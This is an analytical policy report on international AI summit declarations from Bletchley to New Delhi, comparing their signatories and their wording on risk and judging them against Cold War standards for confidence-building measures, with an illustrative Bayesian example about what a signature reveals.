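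However, the declaration offers these countries rather little. Nolan points out that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and the signatories respond by taking note of a voluntary charter. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations", which may especially threaten India's large technology workforce. On this subject, the signatories discuss only reskilling and don't say that anyone might lose a job.

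### Geneva in 2027

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre, back to back with the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

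The agenda is a compromise between the early summits and the later ones. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In July, Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, set out two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second brings safety back, at least in its wording. Ambassador Thomas Schneider has said that Switzerland will build on the outcomes of all four previous summits (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Those would include the warnings at Bletchley and Seoul, but he didn't single them out.

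Switzerland seems more interested in how governments discuss AI than in what they sign. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that it wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for discussing AI governance, which the improvised series of summits has lacked. In August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans.

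By mid-September 2026, Switzerland had apparently not announced a joint declaration or a draft of one, but it seems to expect some political result. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports the government's assurance that sponsors will not influence the official agenda or the summit's political outcomes. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that the federal government puts the cost of organising the event at nearly 6 million francs, and that Rösti was confident of success in September despite this fairly small budget.

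## Can a joint statement of risk build confidence between rival states?

The New Delhi signatories might have learned something about each other if their declaration had included a warning like Bletchley's. Diplomats have argued for decades about whether states can learn this from words alone, and states took a fairly clear position on that question during the Cold War.

### What states expected of a measure in 1975 and 1988

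The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy with the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which 35 states signed, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The main measure was advance notice of large military exercises. A state planning an exercise with more than 25,000 troops would tell all the others at least 21 days ahead and give its purpose, area, rough dates, and the types and numbers of forces involved. The states also agreed to invite each other's observers "in a spirit of reciprocity and goodwill". These measures were voluntary, but a neighbour that saw 30,000 troops exercising without having received a notice would know that something was wrong.

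The Helsinki text even contains something close to a risk acknowledgement. Before the provisions on notification, the states recognised the need to reduce "the dangers of armed conflict and of misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities". They treated this as the reason for the measure, which was the notification itself. They also declared general principles, such as refraining from threats of force, in a separate part of the Act.

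European states' first confidence-building measures allowed little checking. The state holding an exercise decided how many observers could come and on what conditions, and each state chose whether to announce large troop movements that weren't exercises. Ioana Puscas (2024), a researcher at UNIDIR, notes that the Stockholm Document of 1986 was the first to provide for verifiable measures. The Vienna Document of 1990 covered on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information. Requiring a first measure on AI to be verifiable would therefore set a higher standard than European states met in the first eleven years of their own measures.

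The UN Disarmament Commission set out a fuller standard in the 1980s, in guidelines that the United Nations (1988) printed in its disarmament yearbook. Member states endorsed them by consensus in the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions* (1988). Paragraph 2.5.3 covers texts like the summit declarations. Under this paragraph, declarations with "no obligation to take specific measures" may contribute to "an atmosphere of greater mutual trust", but states should develop them further through "more concrete agreements on specific measures".

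Elsewhere in the guidelines, they explain what they wanted from the concrete agreements:

- States should define the details of a measure precisely and clearly, so that others can check compliance.
- At each stage, states must be able to measure and assess the results.
- Voluntary and one-sided steps should become mutual, balanced and politically binding as early as appropriate.
- No state should gain an advantage over the others along the way.
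- A state can show that it is serious only by carrying out its measures consistently over time, because a single application won't overcome old prejudices.

The guidelines deal mainly with armies, whereas the AI summits cover only civil uses. But the guidelines also include non-military measures that bear directly on a state's security, and a measure against AI systems that help terrorists make a nerve agent would surely count. There is also a precedent for applying the guidelines to a new technology, since a United Nations expert group recommended in a report on cyber security (A/70/174) that states take them into consideration.

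George Shultz, the American secretary of state, made a similar point at a UN special session on disarmament in 1988. He said that sweeping statements of principle had their place, but that "noble words can never substitute for concrete deeds".

### Where writers on military AI put declarations

Writers on military AI disagree about whether a statement alone counts as a confidence-building measure. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, has described such measures both narrowly and broadly. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) calls them "information-sharing and transparency-enhancing arrangements". A risk acknowledgement would hardly fit that description, because governments disclose almost nothing about themselves by making one.

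A few months later, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) took a more generous view in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They begin with four traditional categories of confidence-building measures, taken from Marie-France Desjardins, which overlap with those in the UN disarmament office's repository. A bare statement fits none of the four. But they also propose "broad" measures for AI, including talks between academics, public promotion of norms, and a code of conduct or joint statement of principles. They reason that confidence-building measures exist to enhance trust, so one that merely leads to better talks can sometimes be an end in itself.

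They think a statement of principle can show other states that senior officials are paying attention to the risks, but only to the extent that those states find it credible. They also think public statements about testing AI systems carry more weight alongside major investment in the institutions that do the testing. Their examples are mostly principles for how armed forces should use AI, which describe conduct that outsiders might one day observe. An acknowledgement of risk is less closely tied to conduct, since a government can think AI is dangerous and do anything or nothing about it.

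Puscas (2024) describes confidence-building measures as "planned procedures" that states must develop and apply jointly, and a declaration of danger is not a procedure. In an earlier framing paper for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) cites a UN expert report on outer space that divides the measures into those dealing with capabilities and those dealing with behaviour. A risk acknowledgement deals with neither, because it states what governments believe.

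However, she also writes in the framing paper that work on such measures must begin with recognising shared interests, which would put a joint acknowledgement just before the first measure. A later CNAS (2024) report on uncrewed systems similarly discusses which unilateral statements by states could be useful as "precursors" to a full set of international rules.

Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, turns to a "diverse toolbox" of measures because global talks on military AI are deadlocked. When nothing firmer is available, it is tempting to count many things as confidence-building measures, and a joint statement can look like progress. Puscas reports that several states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have warned against letting such measures replace binding law. Britain replied that a treaty alone could not adequately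 reduce the risks or build confidence, and that states would need confidence-building measures to put a treaty into practice. This argument is reasonable for measures that states can carry out, but it offers little support for a joint statement that gives them nothing to carry out.

### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that its sender can send without any direct loss, whether or not it is true. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much such a message can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things. In their best-known example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver hears a message, then picks an action that it wants to be as close to the number as possible. The sender wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the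 distance between the action taken and the action it wanted.

If the bias is zero, the sender can tell the truth. If it is 0.1, an exact report isn't credible, because the sender would always be tempted to exaggerate and the receiver knows it. The sender can then convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing.

A government that is behind in AI would like its rival to be somewhat more frightened of the technology than the evidence justifies, since a frightened rival might slow down. The rival should therefore discount any precise warning about how dangerous AI is, though it might still believe a coarse one such as "the danger is serious". This could be one reason why the summit texts are vague about the size of the danger, although a simpler one is that 28 governments had to agree on the wording.

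A costly signal is an act so burdensome that a government without the stated intention would not imitate it. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government can sink costs by taking on a burden that it bears whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat or promise that it would suffer for breaking later. Signing an acknowledgement of risk does neither, because it takes little time and includes no promise that the government could later break.

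Fearon was mainly concerned with threats. Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance, where a state wants to show that it does not intend to exploit its rival. To do this, it makes a concession large enough that a state with bad intentions wouldn't make it, but small enough that it can bear the loss if the rival turns out to be hostile. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union accepted a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles and then announced large cuts to its army without waiting for the West to do the same. China's cut of a million soldiers is another possible example, because a reduction that large is difficult to fake. Delegates at the special session noted in a draft that China had made the cut on its own initiative, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1988.

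AI makes such signals harder to send. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show an adversary the missiles underneath. The gesture takes little effort, but the adversary can believe it because the missiles are visible. Nobody can see an AI system's programming in the same way, so a state that wanted to prove something about its models would have to let outsiders inspect them. Lying is also easier when a technology provides little evidence of its owner's plans, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security.

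A declaration can also do harm. Horowitz and Scharre warn that statements at odds with a state's actions can "ring hollow", damaging the state's credibility and perhaps the norm itself. They also worry that a broad code without specifics could reduce the momentum for cooperation. Puscas (2022) lists other ways voluntary measures go wrong, including deception, selective implementation and changes of course when domestic politics shift.

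Horowitz and Scharre worry that a country could expose itself to cheating if it held back from a military use of AI because it thought its rivals were following a code. This worry applies much less to risk acknowledgements. No government is likely to hold back because of a sentence about catastrophic harm, so misplaced trust in such a statement would do little damage.

### What a shared text can still do

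Horowitz and Scharre's examples show that firmer measures also have a mixed record, so a joint statement should not have to prevent a crisis to count as useful. India and China had agreements about their disputed border, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020. The agreements probably kept the death toll down, because both sides mostly avoided firearms. The United States and China signed arrangements for encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

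The best argument that a joint statement can build confidence concerns common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose officials in two rival capitals each privately believe that a model could escape its operators' control. Each side would tell the other about a near miss, but only if it expected the other to take the report as a warning and not as a confession of incompetence. Their private beliefs aren't enough for this, because officials in the first capital may not know what those in the second believe, and even if their spies find out, officials in the second may not know that they have. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1969 how much coordination depends on such expectations about what others expect.

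A joint public statement removes much of the uncertainty about the two governments' official positions, because each sees the other endorse it and knows that the other sees this too. But only the signing becomes common knowledge, and each government can still doubt that the other believes the text. Officials may still find the signature useful. They can raise loss of control at the next meeting without first having to show that it's a respectable subject, and a counterpart who dismisses it as science fiction contradicts their own government.

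Joint texts also give later negotiators a vocabulary. Puscas (2024) writes that in new areas of policy, confidence-building measures can help states agree on key terms and on what the risks are. Her example is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members acknowledged in 2013 that a lack of agreed terminology for cyber security created "the risk of misunderstandings". They decided to exchange lists of their national terms voluntarily and to work towards a common glossary later.

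The exchange of lists makes this a proper confidence-building measure, but the summit declarations also gave governments some shared terms. The Bletchley declaration defined frontier AI, and the Seoul ministers' statement gave the governments that endorsed it words for a model that copies itself without permission. Those words would help an official who had to call a foreign counterpart urgently about such a model. According to Lawfare, states without agreed rules lack the language for "naming and shaming" those that behave badly. An acknowledgement of risk isn't a rule, so it provides only part of that language.

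Signing may also expose a government to criticism at home. In an earlier article, from 1994, Fearon argued that domestic audiences punish leaders who back down from a public position, and that democracies can use this to make their signals more believable. A risk acknowledgement promises nothing, but opponents can still quote it. A member of parliament, for example, can ask why a government that warned of catastrophe has no law to prevent one. Horowitz and Scharre write that officials who want more testing can also cite a public statement for support within government. A government that controls its press is less exposed to domestic criticism, because it can sign abroad and say little about it at home.

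Governments often act as though the wording of a joint statement matters. At the 1988 special session, delegates negotiated through the last day and night over a concluding document and still failed to agree on one. They argued about whether to reaffirm a text from ten years earlier, which some states thought was out of date, and they never settled the passages on nuclear-weapon-free zones or on the nuclear capabilities of Israel and South Africa. Although the document would not have destroyed any weapons, the delegates presumably cared about the wording because they expected others to quote it back at them. This suggests that governments agree easily on a text when they don't expect anybody to hold them to it.

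Crawford and Sobel showed that "cheap talk" becomes more informative as interests converge. Horowitz and Scharre compare one kind of declaration to a driver announcing, "I will drive on the right side of the road." The driver has no reason to lie, because he doesn't want a crash either. They suggest that a state could say in advance how its autonomous ships will respond to fire, and that this could work if all sides wanted to avoid an accidental war.

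Rival governments share interests in some parts of AI risk and not in others. None of them wants a model to escape from its own laboratory, or terrorists to get help with a pathogen, but they disagree sharply about who should lead in the technology. A joint warning about terrorists is therefore easy to believe, but each side learns little from it, because everyone already assumed that Beijing, Washington and London opposed terrorists having nerve agents. Governments probably learn more from a joint warning about loss of control, because they might disagree on whether it could happen.

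### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. An observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival government takes AI risk seriously. A government that does would have a 95% chance of signing a joint acknowledgement, while one that doesn't would still have an 80% chance, because signing requires nothing of it and refusing attracts questions.

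The observer can revise the estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Because the two kinds of government were equally likely at the start, the chance that a signatory is serious is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. For a government that refuses to sign, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

A signature therefore raises the observer's estimate that a government is serious by about four percentage points, while a refusal lowers it by 30. Under these assumptions, seven governments in eight would sign, so the observer already expects a signature and learns little from it. The observer learns more from a refusal because it is rare and serious governments almost never refuse.

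Now suppose that signing imposes a burden, such as having to let foreign experts test the signatory's most capable models. Serious governments still sign with probability 0.95, but unserious ones sign with probability only 0.20. A signature then raises the estimated probability that a government is serious to 83%, even if the wording of the acknowledgement is unchanged.

In the third case, signing is again free, but serious governments have another reason to refuse. They might object to other parts of the text, such as sections on trade or energy. If they refuse with probability 0.15, and unserious governments still refuse with probability 0.20, a refusal lowers the estimate only to 43%.

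| Invented case | Serious government signs | Unserious government signs | Estimate after a signature | Estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing is free | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Signing is costly | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% | 6% |
| Signing is free, but some serious governments dislike other parts of the text | 0.85 | 0.80 | 52% | 43% |

In the third case, the observer learns almost nothing from either choice. Adding subjects to a declaration can make it less informative about risk, even if the passage on risk stays the same, because a state that refuses to sign could be objecting to any of them.

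Repeated signatures build less confidence than they might seem to. If a government signed four such texts in a row and each signature were independent evidence, the estimate in the first case would rise from 50% to about 67%. But the signatures aren't independent, since a government that signed the first text because it gave up nothing by doing so will probably sign the next three for the same reason. The 1988 guidelines call for consistent implementation over time, which is much harder for a government to keep up without meaning it.

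The model greatly simplifies by having only two kinds of government, when real governments contain ministries that disagree with each other. It also assumes that the observer knows how often each kind signs, which in practice is most of what the observer is trying to work out. A more suspicious observer would raise their estimate by even less. In the first case, a signature would move an estimate of 20% to just 23%. Governments can also anticipate how observers will interpret a signature. If refusing looks bad, more unserious governments will sign, which will make each signature weaker evidence that a government is serious.

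The model's most important omission is the difference between taking a risk seriously and being safe to deal with. A government might be so convinced of AI's power that it races to develop it first. An observer who became certain of that government's sincerity would know what it believes but not what it intends, which is what confidence-building measures try to clarify. The model also leaves out the benefits of a shared vocabulary and of common knowledge, which depend on both governments signing and only partly on whether they mean it.

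### How a risk acknowledgement measures up

| Criterion from 1975 or 1988 | Does a risk acknowledgement meet it? |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Yes |
| Gives no state an advantage | Yes, because no state gives anything up |
| Mutual | In form: every signatory accepts the same words, but they exchange nothing |
| Relevant to security | Sometimes, for instance if it covers biological weapons or cyberattacks |
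| Precise | Sometimes about the danger, never about what a government will do |
| Concrete | No |
| Open to checking | No: outsiders can confirm that a government signed, but not what it believes |
| Consistent over time | Not so far, since the later summit texts dropped most of the earlier warnings |

A risk acknowledgement fully meets only the undemanding criteria. It fails the tests of concreteness and checking, which separated a confidence-building measure from a declaration in 1988. By that standard, it is a declaration of the kind described in paragraph 2.5.3, which can improve the atmosphere and which states should then develop into something firmer. Horowitz and Scharre's broader category would probably include it, but they would still want action to back it.

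A joint statement of risk can build a little confidence between rival states, mainly by making certain subjects easier for them to discuss. It would build more if governments attached even a small measure to it, as they did at Helsinki. For example, a government that signs a warning about AI and biological weapons could tell the other signatories which of its offices tests models for that danger and whom to call there.

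## What did the changing lists of signatories signal?

The 28 countries at Bletchley could each have joined three later summit texts, for a total of 84 possible endorsements. They gave 73, or about seven in eight, which happens to match the invented example in which signing had no downside. Only one of the 11 absences, Britain's from the Paris statement, came with an official reason. The United States didn't sign that statement either and gave no reason, as Agence Europe noted at the time in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

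### The lists compared

For Seoul, the Ministerial Statement is the fairer comparison, because the leaders' declaration involved only ten countries and the EU.

| Countries in the Bletchley Declaration | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Republic of Korea, Rwanda, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
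| Brazil, China, Ireland | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | No | No |
| Total out of 28 | 25 | 22 | 26 |

Nineteen of the 28 are on the first three lists, and 18 are on all four. The EU is also on all four, as is New Zealand if its late signature to the Bletchley Declaration counts.

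China and the United States appear together only on the first and last lists. Of the two, only the United States signed at Seoul and only China signed at Paris. This pattern does not necessarily reflect a quarrel between them, since Ireland and Brazil have the same record as China, and the Philippines has the same record as the United States.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China, according to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. So each country let the other's text pass in the same year that China did not join the Seoul signatories.

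### Absences that nobody explained

Five countries on the Bletchley list are missing from a later one, with almost no public comment. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are missing from the Paris list, and Nigeria and Türkiye from the New Delhi list. There is no good reason to call any of these absences a refusal.

That word could be misleading in Nigeria's case. The text released by the AI Action Summit lists Nigeria as one of the nine founding members of the platform for public-interest AI. A year later, India offered a declaration on access to AI, a goal close to the platform's, and Nigeria isn't among the signatories. It seems more likely that an official was away or a letter went unanswered than that Nigeria disputed the content.

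Many countries with participants at Paris also did not sign. The statement's first line refers to participants from over 100 countries, and 58 countries signed, leaving more than 40 that did not. Some participants from these countries came from companies or universities, and their governments may not have sent a delegation.

The lists also show only who had signed when they were published. Reuters reported that, according to France's presidency, more countries could sign in the hours after the event. The same six Bletchley countries are missing from the presidency's first list and from the tidier list that the Prime Minister of Canada published. The French foreign ministry later gave a total four higher than the 60 names on the tidier list, but didn't name the additions. Four of the six missing countries are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The matching number is probably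 a coincidence, but some of them could have joined quietly that spring.

The New Delhi column is on firmer ground, since none of the late additions was a Bletchley country.

### The wording compared

| What the signatories named | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | No, only "severe risks" | No | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes, as "issues of control" | Yes, as evasion of human oversight | No | No |
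| Weapons | No, only biotechnology | Yes, chemical and biological | No | No |
| A special responsibility of developers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A dated next step on risk | No, only a meeting in 2024 | Yes, though only as an ambition | No | No |
| Countries on the latest named list | 29 | 27 | 58 | 90 |

The table is coarse and doesn't count, for example, the Paris statement's sentence on information integrity. But it does show that the warnings dropped off abruptly. The ministers' statement at Seoul covered four of the five subjects in May 2024, and the Paris statement covered none nine months later.

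Governments moved from stating developers' responsibility to acknowledging the voluntary steps companies had taken. The "particularly strong responsibility" in the Bletchley declaration became "the particular responsibility of developers" in the Australian government's copy of the Seoul text. The Paris signatories only noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and the New Delhi signatories recognised "industry-led voluntary measures".

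Governments at Bletchley and Seoul looked ahead to the next summit. The Paris signatories instead listed other events, including a summit in Kigali, a forum hosted by Thailand and the World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai. Rwanda, Thailand and China all signed. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention a next meeting.

### Do longer lists produce weaker texts?

Of the four declarations, the two with fewer signatories contain the stronger warnings. The obvious explanation is that each additional government might object to something, so a host that wants many signatories has to remove any wording that one of them might dislike.

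Four cases can't establish this. If the strength of the warnings were unrelated to the length of the list, the two strongest texts would still have the two shortest lists one time in six. The cases also aren't independent. Britain chaired the first summit and co-chaired the second, while India co-chaired the third and chaired the fourth. The same four texts would therefore also fit the theory that British chairs favour warnings more than Indian chairs do, or that governments became less interested in the subject over time.

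Some evidence suggests that the New Delhi text came before its list of signatories. The wording was already settled in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated before the summit, but the opening paragraph had a blank for the number of countries, and the list at the end consisted of the letters A, B and C. The governments that joined in the last week can't have weakened the text, although India may have written it with a long list of signatories in mind.

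A UN General Assembly resolution on AI and sustainable development, quoted by Natorski, also counts against the simple version of the theory. In it, states accepted that improper or malicious uses of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". This wording is mild, but it goes further than what governments said at New Delhi, and the Assembly has about twice as many members as India had endorsing countries. So a large group can agree to use the word "risks". However, the resolution predates the change of government in Washington. India may have had to drop the word to keep the United States as a signatory, in which case one government's objection mattered more than the number of governments.

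### New governments in Washington and London

The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, whose declaration was the first that the United States did not endorse. The change of government is surely part of the reason. But the same administration endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, so a change of government can't explain why the United States returned.

It also does little to explain why the warnings disappeared, because while Joe Biden was still president, French officials had already planned to make safety one of five topics.

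Britain fits less well. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's had promised binding rules, which should have made it keener than its predecessor on statements about risk. By mid-January 2025, Keir Starmer, the prime minister, was saying that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", according to Agence Europe. The government's tone had changed a few weeks before Paris, but the statement wouldn't have required Britain to regulate anything. Labour was also in office both when Britain refused to sign in 2025 and when it gave its endorsement in 2026.

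Elsewhere, new leaders made no visible difference. Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea changed leaders between the first summit and the fourth, and they are on every list. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had the same leaders in February 2025 as in November 2023, yet they are missing from the Paris list. China also had the same leadership throughout.

### Hosts and their guests

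Each host has had a lot of control over its summit. Natorski contrasts the leading role of the British, Korean and French governments with the "invited ad hoc roles" of companies, academics and other outside participants. Without fixed criteria for joining, a list of signatories partly reflects whom the host knows. Velasco and colleagues wanted to reduce the host's control over invitations by having a core group with such criteria, for example a country's AI capabilities or whether leading developers are based there.

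Some of the newcomers had geographic or historical ties to the host. Thirteen countries joined a summit text for the first time at Paris, not counting those already covered by the EU. Five of them were France's neighbour Monaco and the former French territories of Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal. Another 34 countries joined for the first time at New Delhi, including six of India's neighbours: Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Seven countries on the Paris list did not join at New Delhi, including Monaco and Djibouti.

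The host also helps explain why Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration, since India has stayed on good terms with Moscow and the three earlier hosts have supported Ukraine. But the text must have helped too. Natorski says Russia and Iran have consistently opposed AI resolutions at the UN, and that both tried to obstruct UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in the name of national sovereignty. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which includes a phrase about respecting national sovereignty and imposes no obligations.

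Hosts also chose the summit's subject. Before the Paris summit, France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* described the event's aim as "more sustainable AI working for collective progress and in the public interest". So the word "sustainable", which Washington reportedly objected to, came from the host's plan.

Invitations can't explain why some governments attended but did not sign. Vance spoke at the Paris summit, British officials were still negotiating on its last day, and a Chinese delegation attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul.

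### What the texts were about

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues described three possible scopes for the series. The summits could cover the governance of advanced AI, as at Bletchley, add its opportunities, as at Seoul, or also include general AI issues, as France planned. They thought the widest scope might attract more participants but warned that it could entangle the summits in "broader social and regulatory debates", such as those over social media.

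Both of the memo's predictions came true within weeks. The Paris list was twice as long as Seoul's, and the only danger its signatories named was to information integrity, the issue on which Vance had just attacked the Europeans. The memo was right about the kind of problem to expect, but this doesn't prove that the sentence on information integrity kept the United States from signing.

Natorski attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". That may be right for the United States, though the evidence comes from press reports. It is probably wrong for Britain, which officially complained about governance and national security. CSIS writes that the two countries declined "for very different reasons".

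The vocabulary can't fully explain the American choices, because the United States had accepted much of it before. In the Seoul Declaration, ten leaders, including Biden and Sunak, called for frameworks that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable technology. The ministers' text the next day had a section on inclusivity. These words became a problem only under a new government, and the United States signed again when a text left them out. The change of government and the change of subject together account for whether the United States signed each of the four texts. However, only two of those decisions were the Trump administration's, so this explanation has not been tested much.

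The same combination doesn't explain Britain's choice, since Labour has no known quarrel with inclusion or sustainability. More simply, Britain made the same choice as the United States all four times. So did Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, all close security partners of the United States. But Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States at least as much and all signed at Paris, which weakens the suspicion that friendly governments followed its lead there.

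The subject of each text explains China's choices reasonably well. China joined an early text that left national policy alone and two later ones that were mostly about access and development. The only text it didn't join included plans for outside testing and risk thresholds. Brazil's identical record is a reason for caution, since nobody has suggested that Brazil declined to join because of testing.

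### Did governments change their minds about the danger?

The 18 countries on every list far more likely signed whatever text the host gave them than changed their beliefs about AI risk with each declaration. They signed warnings about catastrophe in 2023 and about terrorists with AI-designed nerve agents in 2024, but by 2026 the text they signed contained no warnings. Over the same period, the scientific report that most of them supported described stronger evidence of danger. At least one of the 18, Australia, saw no reversal. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the Paris statement as a continuation of the earlier texts.

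The lists are also poor evidence about Britain and China. Britain declined to sign at Paris and asked for more on security. China did not sign at Seoul, but six months earlier it had accepted that catastrophic harm was possible.

The United States is the only country whose view is likely to have changed. The evidence for this comes from the speeches by Vance and Kratsios, since neither of the texts put to their government contained a serious warning that it could accept or refuse.

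For the same reason, the fact that China and the United States both signed the same declaration again in 2026 shouldn't count as a return to the acknowledgement of risk they shared at Bletchley. Signing at New Delhi didn't require either country to say whether it still thought AI could do catastrophic harm.

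## Is this the most widely adopted confidence measure on AI, and did firmer measures follow?

More governments have joined the Bletchley Declaration than have adopted any of the practical measures proposed by the 2023 workshop, mainly because governments have adopted so few of those measures with one another. But far more governments have endorsed several UN and military texts, some of which also name dangers. The summit acknowledgements are therefore the most widely adopted confidence measure only if that term is defined narrowly. The United States and China agreed on some firmer steps in 2026, but there is little evidence that the summits led to them.

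### The workshop's proposals, counted

This count includes only agreements between governments. It leaves out voluntary steps by companies, which write nearly all model cards, and national laws that require similar measures.

| Proposal | Governments that have adopted it together | Are rivals among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents | Yes, if the channel comes to work |
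| Incident sharing | The same two, through the same channel | Yes, on the same condition |
| Model, transparency and system cards | None | No |
| Content provenance and watermarks | None, beyond a UN resolution that encourages them | Only in the resolution |
| Collaborative red teaming | Up to ten: nine countries and the EU, through the network of AI safety institutes | No, China is outside the network |
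| Table-top exercises | No lasting arrangement on the public record | Apparently not |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | The same ten, to some extent | Not yet |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models and report serious incidents involving the most capable ones. This gives 27 governments common rules on two of the proposals, nearly as many as the 29 countries in the Bletchley Declaration. But the Act wasn't passed to keep member states from misjudging each other's intentions, so it's hard to call it a confidence-building measure.

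Rivals have also adopted similar measures separately. China and the EU each have rules on labelling AI-generated content, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists China's rules among the country's efforts to reduce risk. Such rules may well make forgeries easier to spot, but neither side promised the other anything, so a government that suspected a foreign deepfake would still have nobody to ask about it.

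Incident records have grown without much help from governments. Zeng and colleagues cite the OECD's incident monitor, where recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD compiles these from news reports, so the data won't include near misses that a laboratory or an army kept quiet. The workshop wanted states to share near misses too.

### Longer lists elsewhere

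Shoker and colleagues thought governments could add the workshop's ideas to commitments they already had, such as the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023. By November 2024, the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, including Britain but not China or Russia. The endorsers accept that armed forces should test AI systems rigorously and be able to switch off one that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to publish some information about how they put this into practice, which makes the Political Declaration more like a confidence-building measure than any of the AI summit texts are.

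A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in the same month. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" there. Natorski quotes its prediction that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations". The governments also noted, rather indirectly, concerns about unreliable systems and unintended escalation. So the United States and China had endorsed a joint text about the dangers of AI nine months before Bletchley.

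The later REAIM summits won less support from rival powers. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a blueprint that listed arms races, miscalculation and escalation among the risks, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, Reuters counted only 35 endorsements from the 85 countries attending, and neither the United States nor China endorsed. Those 35 governments encouraged one another to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. This is close to the workshop's eighth idea, that states should disclose how they test and approve their systems. Two weeks later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains nothing so specific.

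The most widely backed text is a UN General Assembly resolution adopted in March 2024, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". The United States drafted it, and more than 120 governments, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution covers only non-military AI. In it, member states recognise that improper or malicious use could lead to discrimination, undermine information integrity, make accidents more likely and compound threats from malicious actors. They do not mention catastrophe or models that escape human control.

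The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so all 193 members accepted it. But a government can join a consensus by staying silent, so the number of co-sponsors better indicates how many actively wanted the text. Even that number is four times the size of the Bletchley list.

In December 2023, the Assembly also adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States and Britain voted for it, Russia voted against and China abstained. Its supporters expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons to non-state actors.

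| Text | Governments | United States | China | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | 193, without a vote | Yes | Yes | Discrimination, harm to information integrity, accidents, malicious use |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 in favour | Yes | Abstained | Arms race, easier resort to conflict, spread to non-state actors |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | None |
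| REAIM call to action, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Unreliable systems, unintended escalation |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Arms races, miscalculation, escalation |
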